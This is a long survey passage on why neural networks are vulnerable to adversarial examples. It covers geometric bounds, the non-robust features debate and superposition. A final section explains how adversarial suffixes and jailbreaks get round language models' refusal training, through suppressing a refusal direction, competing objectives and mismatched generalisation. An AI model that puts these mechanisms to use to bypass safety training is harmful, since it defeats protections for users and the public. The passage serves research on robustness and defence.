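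Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between the classes tilts, so it lies too close to the data. Suppose all the training images have nearly the same value in some pixel. Because the pixel hardly varies, a large weight on it hardly affects accuracy, but an attacker can change the pixel. The same applies to any combination of pixels that is almost constant across the training images. In their experiments, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt. Their objection shows that having many inputs is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but dimension could still matter, since images with more values can have more of these nearly constant combinations.

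### Concentration of measure

The linear argument concerns one kind of model, but stronger claims apply to every possible classifier. These claims rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space.

Nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. On a sphere of radius 1, the part within 0.09 of the plane through the equator makes up 9% of the surface in three dimensions and about 95% in 500 dimensions. A point's distance from that plane is the size of its coordinate in the north direction. The squares of its 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045.

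Suppose a classifier labels points on the northern half "cat" and points on the southern half "dog". On the ordinary sphere, 55% of points are either in the southern half or within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. In 500 dimensions the share is at least 94%. In 3,072 dimensions it is all but about one point in seven million, so almost every point labeled "cat" is within 0.1 of one labeled "dog".

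Redrawing the boundary doesn't help. The isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all regions covering half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points near it, so a region of any other shape would have even more cats near it. The inequality generalises the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest edge.

A version of the inequality for Gaussian noise applies to real images more directly, because the researcher chooses the noise and so knows its distribution exactly. Gilmer et al. used it in their 2019 paper on errors in noise. If a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error, although a typical copy is about 55 standard deviations from the original photograph. However, this result concerns the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not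 from the clean image, where an attacker usually starts.

### Two spheres and a nearly perfect network

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million test points.

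They then attacked it with PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

Their theorem links a model's error rate on the inner sphere, $\mu$, to the average distance $d$ from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. For any model at all, $d$ can be no larger than roughly

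$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million, ten thousand times lower, only doubles the distance to 0.21. Sixty trained networks of three designs, one of them with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit while their error rates were still high enough to measure. Given how often they erred, their errors were about as far away as the geometry allows.

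The theorem in *Adversarial Spheres* assumes that the model makes some errors, but a model can avoid them on the paper's dataset. A network built from squared terms learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the range needed for a perfect one. The errors in the coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point in the directions where the coefficients are most wrong. The theorem therefore does not prove that robustness is impossible, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should classify both natural and attacked points almost perfectly from a modest amount of data.

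Real images are also not spread evenly over a sphere. Handwritten digits vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a model's errors could in principle lie far out along a direction of high variation. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set of errors for MNIST. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59 in the l-2 norm. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness than ordinary training achieves.

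### A limit for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier make errors on ordinary data. They treated images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. For a random image from a class, they proved that the probability of its being either misclassified already or within l-2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different answer is at least

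$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube and assigns the class to no more than half of it. $U_c$ is the class's highest density relative to that of images spread evenly over the cube, for which $U_c = 1$. If the class's images are evenly spread, at least 99.97% of them are either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. For CIFAR-10, that distance is an average change of fewer than five brightness levels per value in the image.

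No real class of images is spread evenly over the cube, since an image drawn that way looks like static. If every value in a class stayed in the darker half of its range, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18, which is an average change of a third of the brightness range. Photographs are far more constrained, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. If they lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, $U_c$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which makes $U_c$ finite, but the bound may still be too weak to guarantee anything.

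The theorem is also weak for the attack that researchers use most. At an l-infinity bound of 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even for evenly spread images, so the result is uninformative. A tighter version helps when the class occupies only a small part of the cube. The theorem also counts any nearby image that the classifier labels differently, even an ambiguous one for which a person might accept the new label.

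Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that dimension was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness is the same at every size once $\epsilon$ is scaled to match. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on larger digits, but the researchers attributed this to weak training. They then compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, even after training on attacked images. The researchers concluded that variety within a class matters more than the number of pixels. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

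### People, nonlinear networks and robust training

People aren't fooled by the same photographs, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the size of the input. Shafahi's theorem applies to any rule for labelling images, including a person's. Human robustness therefore implies that photographs don't meet the conditions under which the theorem guarantees that small changes can change the label.

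Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus on the dimension of the category rather than the dimension of the input. They generate many "cat" images by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network assigns "cat" a probability above 90%. They then estimate how many independent directions these images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate is about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, so almost any image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat. Natural photographs of a class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions. The authors argue that people are robust because human categories occupy few dimensions.

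Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional categories. The categories of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, but some images from their lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses and dogs instead of noise. The correlation fits the theory, though the method itself produces part of it. When a small change to a noise image is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the resulting images stay nearly as varied as the noise they started from, so a high dimension and a short distance are partly the same measurement. Natural photographs are also a narrow stand-in for the images a person would call a cat, which include photographs of cats with faint noise on every pixel.

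Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them nearly so on purpose, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. When they moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's score for each class followed a series of straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. They also tested a network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only near a stored reference point. This network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits. But RBF units generalise poorly, and deeper RBF networks proved hard to train.

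Theorists have since proved versions of the claim for nonlinear networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks with random weights, and describes earlier proofs that a single gradient step finds them in some other random networks. These results show that adversarial examples can exist without training, but the proofs don't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. The linear explanation is also limited in practice, since PGD, a multi-step attack, outperforms the one-step attack.

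Robust training is a harder problem for the simple version of the argument. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial versions of digit images, its error under the one-step attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without such training. Each image had 784 values in both cases, so the number of input values can't explain the difference.

In logistic regression, training on the worst permitted version of each image subtracts $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ from the score for the right answer, so it penalises the sum that the attacker exploits. A deep network can also keep its output almost constant around each training image while still giving different images different answers, which a linear model can't do. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that robust training also removes the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. High-dimensional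 inputs give the attacker an opportunity, but how vulnerable a network is depends on what it has learned, so many researchers turned to the patterns in the data that networks learn to rely on.

### What the account predicts for text

An attacker working through text can only pick whole tokens from a fixed list. If brittleness comes from many small changes adding up, text attacks should therefore be weaker per input position, and each change should be easy to notice.

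Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem about attackers who can change a few values completely, which is closer to replacing words. For images spread evenly over the space of possible images, changing about $3\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ values is almost always enough to cause a misclassification. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is 166 values, or 5% of the total. If the same rule held for a message of 100 tokens, the attacker would have to replace 30. Sensible messages are a tiny fraction of all strings of tokens, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an attacker would have to change a much larger share of a short text than of an image.

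Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested the prediction with two attacks on the same language model. One replaced input tokens, and the other directly altered the tokens' embeddings. Both aimed to make the model continue a text with exact words that Fort had chosen. On a model with 70 million parameters, forcing one output token required replacing about eight input tokens, or altering only about 1/24 of the numbers in a single token's embedding. Altering the embeddings was nearly 200 times as effective per position. After Fort adjusted for how much of the input each attack controlled, their effectiveness differed by less than a factor of two, as the dimension account predicts.

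Forcing a model to produce exact words is harder than a typical jailbreak, in which many different replies would satisfy the attacker. A jailbreaker can also write a prompt of any length, which adds choices, and can use role-play or a false pretext. The high-dimensional explanation doesn't account for these last two methods, which work through the meaning of the text. Its clearest prediction is that an attacker who finds it hard to search over words may do better against a vision-language model by adjusting the pixels of an attached image, because the image is converted into vectors that enter the language model alongside those for the text.

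## Non-robust features as an explanation

Training rewards an image classifier only for right answers. If a faint texture separates cats from dogs as well as their ears do, the network will learn to use the texture, even if no person has ever noticed it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks exploit such patterns. On their account, an adversarial change to a picture of a cat removes real evidence for "cat" and adds real evidence for "dog", but people don't see this evidence. An attacker can combine many small changes to a high-dimensional input, and this account is meant to explain why some of those changes affect the network so much.

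### Definitions and a two-feature example

Suppose there are two classes, with label $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs. Ilyas and his co-authors define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

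It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value the attacker can force. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but the attacker can make it misleading.

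In the invented example below, each image has two measurements, both normally distributed within each class. The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.2.

| | Ear shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats and for dogs | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |
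| Accuracy using this measurement alone | 84% | 98% |
| The same, under attack | 79% | 2% |

Texture predicts the class of ordinary images better than ear shape does, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. In this setting, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives ear shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of $0.1/0.05^2 = 40$. Using both measurements, it correctly classifies 99% of ordinary images and 8% of attacked ones.

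Ilyas and colleagues analysed classes with normal distributions like these and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's bound treats a change of 0.2 as equally large in either measurement. To the classifier, it is a fifth of a standard deviation in ear shape but four standard deviations in texture. They then proved what happens when the classifier trains against an attacker with a small l-2 bound. It learns the same class averages, but it behaves as if each variance $s$ were larger:

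$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

This is their formula for measurements that vary independently. The term $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's bound. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the variance assumed for ear shape rises from 1 to 1.19, and the variance assumed for texture rises from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights become 0.84 for ear shape and 0.85 for texture. Accuracy on ordinary images drops to 86%, and accuracy under the attack in the table rises to 76%.

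Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also comes from large weights on directions in which the data hardly vary, but those directions contribute almost nothing to accuracy. In the non-robust features explanation, such a direction is the best evidence available, and removing it lowers accuracy.

### Rebuilding the training set

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to identify them. They started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that they had trained on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They define its features as the numbers in its second-to-last layer, which the final layer weights and combines to classify an image.

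For each training image, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. Anything left of the random image was unrelated to that label, so in principle only the features used by the robust network could predict it. They then trained a new network on these images, with no attacks, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the robust one to rebuild the images.

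| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at l-2 bound 0.25 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | On attacked images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

An l-2 bound of 0.5 allows an average change of about 2.3 brightness levels per value, so these attackers are weak. Even against them, the rebuilt images gave much less protection than training on attacked images. Still, the robustness must have come from the images, because nothing else differed from ordinary training. So neither ordinary training nor this type of network produces fully vulnerable classifiers on every dataset. The result doesn't show that the data are the only cause, or prove that the rebuilt images contain only robust features.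 Rebuilding the images by gradient descent could have altered other features too, and the researchers had to assume that it did not.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

Their other experiment asked whether the attacker's changes alone carry usable information about the new class. It had four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list, so that all cats become "deer".
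3. Use PGD, within an l-2 bound of 0.5, to alter the image until the network gives the target class as its answer.
4. Label the altered image with the target class, and train a new network on nothing but these images.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The test set is the original one, with clean images and correct labels. The researchers also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish.

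| Labels in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | On the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is more surprising, although the accuracy is lower. Every image that looks like a cat in that training set is labelled "deer". A network that learned to recognise cats by their visible shape would label real cats "deer" and score close to 0% on the test, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could only reach 43.7% by learning from the perturbations which patterns another network uses to recognise cats, and then finding those patterns in unaltered photographs of cats.

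The experiment therefore shows that at least some of the changes made by a standard attack are evidence about the target class that holds for ordinary images. It does not show how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on such evidence, since a network can learn from a pattern in isolation that it would barely use when ears and whiskers are also informative. It also does not show that all adversarial examples work this way, and according to a footnote in the paper, they may have other causes too.

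### Leaks, bugs and black squares

The online machine-learning journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed, and that two of the people who repeated the relabelling experiment, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical.

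In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that visible features contributed to the random-target result. Random labels start out uncorrelated with these features, but an attack that pushes a picture toward "cat" might also make it look very slightly more like a cat, and a network could learn from this faint correlation. To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear model on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. Its test accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target images, well above chance, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule images, below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the original paper's ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than he suggests. A linear model can also miss leaks that a deep network would find. The fixed-rule result survives this test because the visible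 features in those images point to the wrong class, and any leak is too weak to reverse that.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) challenges the title claim of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) with perturbations designed to contain no features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network toward the wrong class while pushing the other ten toward the right one. If a pattern is real evidence for "dog", the other networks should respond to it too, so the attack has to avoid it. Within a bound of 8/255, this attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network predicted the attacker's target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

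He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The "shifted" column gives the share of clean test images that the new network mislabelled in the same way as the training set, for example by labelling a cat "deer".

| Attack used to make the training images | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity bound 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same bound | 2.5% | 75.9% |
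| PGD, l-2 bound 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same bound | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost nothing except what a person would have learned from the same mislabelled pictures. Adversarial examples without transferable features therefore exist, and they are easy to make if one tries. His PGD results also qualify the original finding. Ilyas's group say that networks trained on their fixed-rule data learned the non-robust patterns in preference to the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's l-infinity version the network relied more on the visible ones (40.4% against 23.7%).

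Nakkiran added an example in which the data have no non-robust features by any sensible definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. It was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit a mislabelled black square that sits among correctly labelled ones, the network has to change its answer over a very short distance, and it evidently does so in many more places than it needs to.

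Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who also wrote the original paper, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because a network with no bugs would still use brittle features if these improved its accuracy. This position is reasonable and their experiments support it, but it is a good deal weaker than "not bugs". They also observed that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their prediction that attacks transfer between networks that have learned the same features.

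Another objection is that the relabelled images just transfer what the first network learned. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary images from another model's errors, or from the labels a model gives to images from an unrelated dataset. Learning from adversarial perturbations is then one case of this more general effect. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and argue that it supports their explanation. If a model labels a horse as a frog because the background is green, a new network trained on that error learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. The new network can classify real images this way only if the associations it copied were already useful for classifying them.

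Nakkiran's objection to the definitions is harder to answer. Usefulness depends only on images that occur in the data, whereas robustness also depends on altered images, which may never occur. For any robust feature, one can define a second feature that equals it on every real image and has the opposite sign on everything else. The second feature is just as useful and completely non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features and their presence doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a milder case, a "contaminated" feature that mixes a robust, useful part with a useless part that the attacker can move. Ilyas's group concede that their definitions allow this. They reply that contaminated features could not have produced their results, since an attack would flip only the useless part and a network trained on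 the resulting images would learn nothing about real ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the theory than its formal definitions.

### What the features consist of

A non-robust feature might be an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the object, such as a quirk of the cameras used for one class, or a small piece of something people do recognise, like the edge of a nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* by combining the two experiments above. They trained a network on relabelled images, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt with a robust network, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would score 10%.

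With random targets, the classifier scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10, depending on how robust the rebuilding network was. With a fixed rule, which should push the score below chance if the features were separate, it scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the fixed-rule scores were between 22% and 25%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small patterns bound up with larger, recognisable ones. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak, because scores on the stricter fixed-rule test are only a few points above chance. All of the evidence also depends on the rebuilt images being free of non-robust features, which later work gives reason to doubt.

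In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides labelling. They rebuilt training images with ordinary and robust networks, as Ilyas's group had, and used the images to train new networks on tasks that need no labels: recognising two altered copies of one picture as a pair, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached using the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these tasks and ordinary labelling was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

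Li's group concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for the task that produced them and little else. This is a genuine finding, but whether it makes them "not real features" depends on the definition. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that the patterns help to classify new photographs. Li's group reproduced that result but added a stricter requirement, that a real feature should help with many kinds of learning. Robust features come much closer to meeting it.

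They also thought that training on the rebuilt set gave little robustness. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, an ordinary network trained on these images kept 18.9% accuracy at an l-2 bound of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% in the original paper. At an l-infinity bound of 4/255, the best accuracy was about 12%. Part of that drop comes from allowing larger changes, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an l-2 norm of 0.87.

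Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. In their replication, a network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a network trained on attacked images kept 61.6%. When they used the network trained on the rebuilt images to rebuild the images again, the results looked much like those from an ordinary network, with little visible trace of the class. They attribute this to robust features containing non-robust ones, as Springer's group had argued, so that ordinary training picks out the non-robust ones again and a dataset can't force a network to use the robust version.

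The same researchers measured how common Nakkiran's kind of bug is in attacks not designed to produce it. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and compared the four networks' average answer on each picture before and after the attack. If the average moved about as far as it would between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the attack had changed shared features. If it moved less than a tenth of that distance, they counted the example as a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that were bugs by this standard.

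| l-infinity bound | Ordinary network | Network trained to have a flatter loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the usual bound of 8/255, almost every successful attack changes something that the other networks also respond to, but most successful attacks at 1/255 do not. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford's group applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Only 3.9% of the deliberately constructed bugs kept it, and most of the bugs went back to the correct label.

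The right-hand column shows results for sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removes many of the bugs but leaves the features as brittle as before. The average l-2 change an attacker needed to alter the shared features was 0.38 with or without this method, compared with 1.61 after training on attacked images. This is good evidence that the bugs and the brittle features are distinct weaknesses, since the method affects only the bugs. However, the measure assumes that whatever several networks share comes from the data, and networks of the same design, trained in the same way, could also share a flaw that comes from the design.

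### Superposition

Research on the internals of neural networks suggests another property they may share. A layer with 500 numbers can represent at most 500 features if each has its own direction at right angles to all the others. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others.

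An attacker can add these small errors up. In an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer represents "dog" along one direction, and 1,000 other features, which need not have anything to do with dogs, each overlap with it by 0.05. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.02 so as to raise the "dog" reading, the reading rises by $1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$, as much as if a dog were fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of sum over pixels, whereas this one is over features inside the network.

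Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that vulnerability in very small networks rose more than threefold as superposition set in, and that it tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, could change the robustness of toy models by changing the amount of superposition, and could also reduce superposition by training on attacked inputs. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. This result fits the theory but doesn't establish the direction of causation, since training on attacked images changes a network in many other ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attack patterns from how features were arranged in small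 models, and found similar behaviour in an image transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

The two explanations differ over where the brittleness comes from. In the example of ear shape and texture, the brittle pattern is in the data, and a network with unlimited room to store features would still use it. Under superposition, people could recognise every feature, and the brittleness comes from how the network stores them. The relabelling experiment is hard for superposition to explain. If the attacker's changes only exploited one network's storage, a new network shouldn't learn anything from them that holds for real photographs. Supporters of superposition can answer that networks trained on the same data pack their features in similar ways. There is some evidence for that, but the explanation then depends partly on the dataset. These experiments also don't rule out that superposition is common alongside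 brittle features in the data.

### Do people see the features?

Ilyas's group describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tested whether adversarial perturbations affect human vision. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

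Anything that degrades a picture will cause mistakes, so the experiment included two controls. In one, the perturbation was flipped upside down before being added, which kept its statistics but broke its alignment with the picture. In the other, people had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", when the picture showed neither, for instance an aeroplane altered toward "dog". They picked the class the attack targeted more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on pictures with the flipped perturbation.

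People could see the perturbations, which were 32 brightness levels in the main test and 40 in the aeroplane test, compared with the usual 8. People given unlimited time generally still chose the right label. Elsayed's group also required the attack to fool ten different networks, which selected for patterns that many kinds of vision might share. The group noticed informally that the attacks broke up object edges and altered textures.

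Later experiments dropped the time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy that the attack had pushed toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. This test is very sensitive, and a slight preference between two strange pictures is far from mistaking a vase for a cat, but the result does mean that "imperceptible" is too strong a word for these changes.

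*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations of similar size from ordinary networks and from robust networks, which are trained on attacked images. Those from ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported seeing, while those from robust networks often changed it completely. This would be expected if robust networks rely on features closer to those people use. It also fits a test by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which people labelled only about 90% of strongly attacked images correctly. People therefore are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that ordinary networks use, but give them very little weight. This is more consistent with entangled features than with artefacts unconnected to the object.

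In one of the *Distill* comments, however, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learn to classify images using only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. So some useful patterns may be beyond human recognition, although a network's ability to use them in isolation again doesn't show how much it uses them in ordinary photographs.

### Adversarial strings and the causes of jailbreaks

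The definition of a non-robust feature can't be applied directly to jailbreaks, because it involves the worst change within a permitted set, and jailbreaks have no such set. Automated attacks on language models often produce strings of apparent gibberish that make the model comply when added to a harmful request. Even without a strict definition, one can ask whether such a string exploits an accident of one model's weights or carries information that the model learned from its training data and uses for ordinary purposes.

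There is some evidence that adversarial strings for language models also exploit non-robust features. In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that adding the same string to different requests gave the replies shared characteristics, so the string did more than switch off refusal. They also extracted strings that captured general characteristics of entirely harmless data, and some of these strings weakened the model's safety training as well. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open models depends largely on one direction in each model's internal activity, and that an adversarial string they studied suppressed it. The activity along this direction resembles a non-robust feature because it separates harmful from harmless requests in ordinary use, and an attacker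 can change it without changing what a person would take the request to mean. Neither paper tests whether a fresh model can learn something true about ordinary requests from the strings alone, which would be the direct counterpart of the relabelling experiment.

Many jailbreaks contain no gibberish, and a reader can see what they are for. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for these. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by doing badly at one of the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so it may understand a request in an obscure format but have almost no experience of refusing requests in that format.

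They tested the idea by designing attacks around the two causes and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. Combined attacks succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests. This success is some evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show which of the two causes made a given attack work, and many of the attacks drew on both.

Competing objectives have no equivalent in an image classifier, which has only one objective. A classifier fooled by a texture has misidentified what the picture shows, whereas a language model that complies with a cleverly framed request may have interpreted it correctly. Mismatched generalisation is closer to distribution shift, while non-robust features cause errors on images almost identical to ordinary ones.

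The accounts overlap in one case. If nearly all the harmful requests in safety training were plainly worded, plain wording would be a useful cue for when to refuse, and an attacker could remove it by rephrasing. That cue would fit the idea of a brittle feature, though not the formal definition, and relying on it would also be a case of mismatched generalisation. But the remedies differ. Developers try to stop a model from relying on a brittle feature, whereas Wei and his co-authors call for safety training as broad and sophisticated as the model's other abilities. Even this would not remove the conflict between following instructions and refusing them, because developers want the model to do both.

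## Transfer of attacks between models

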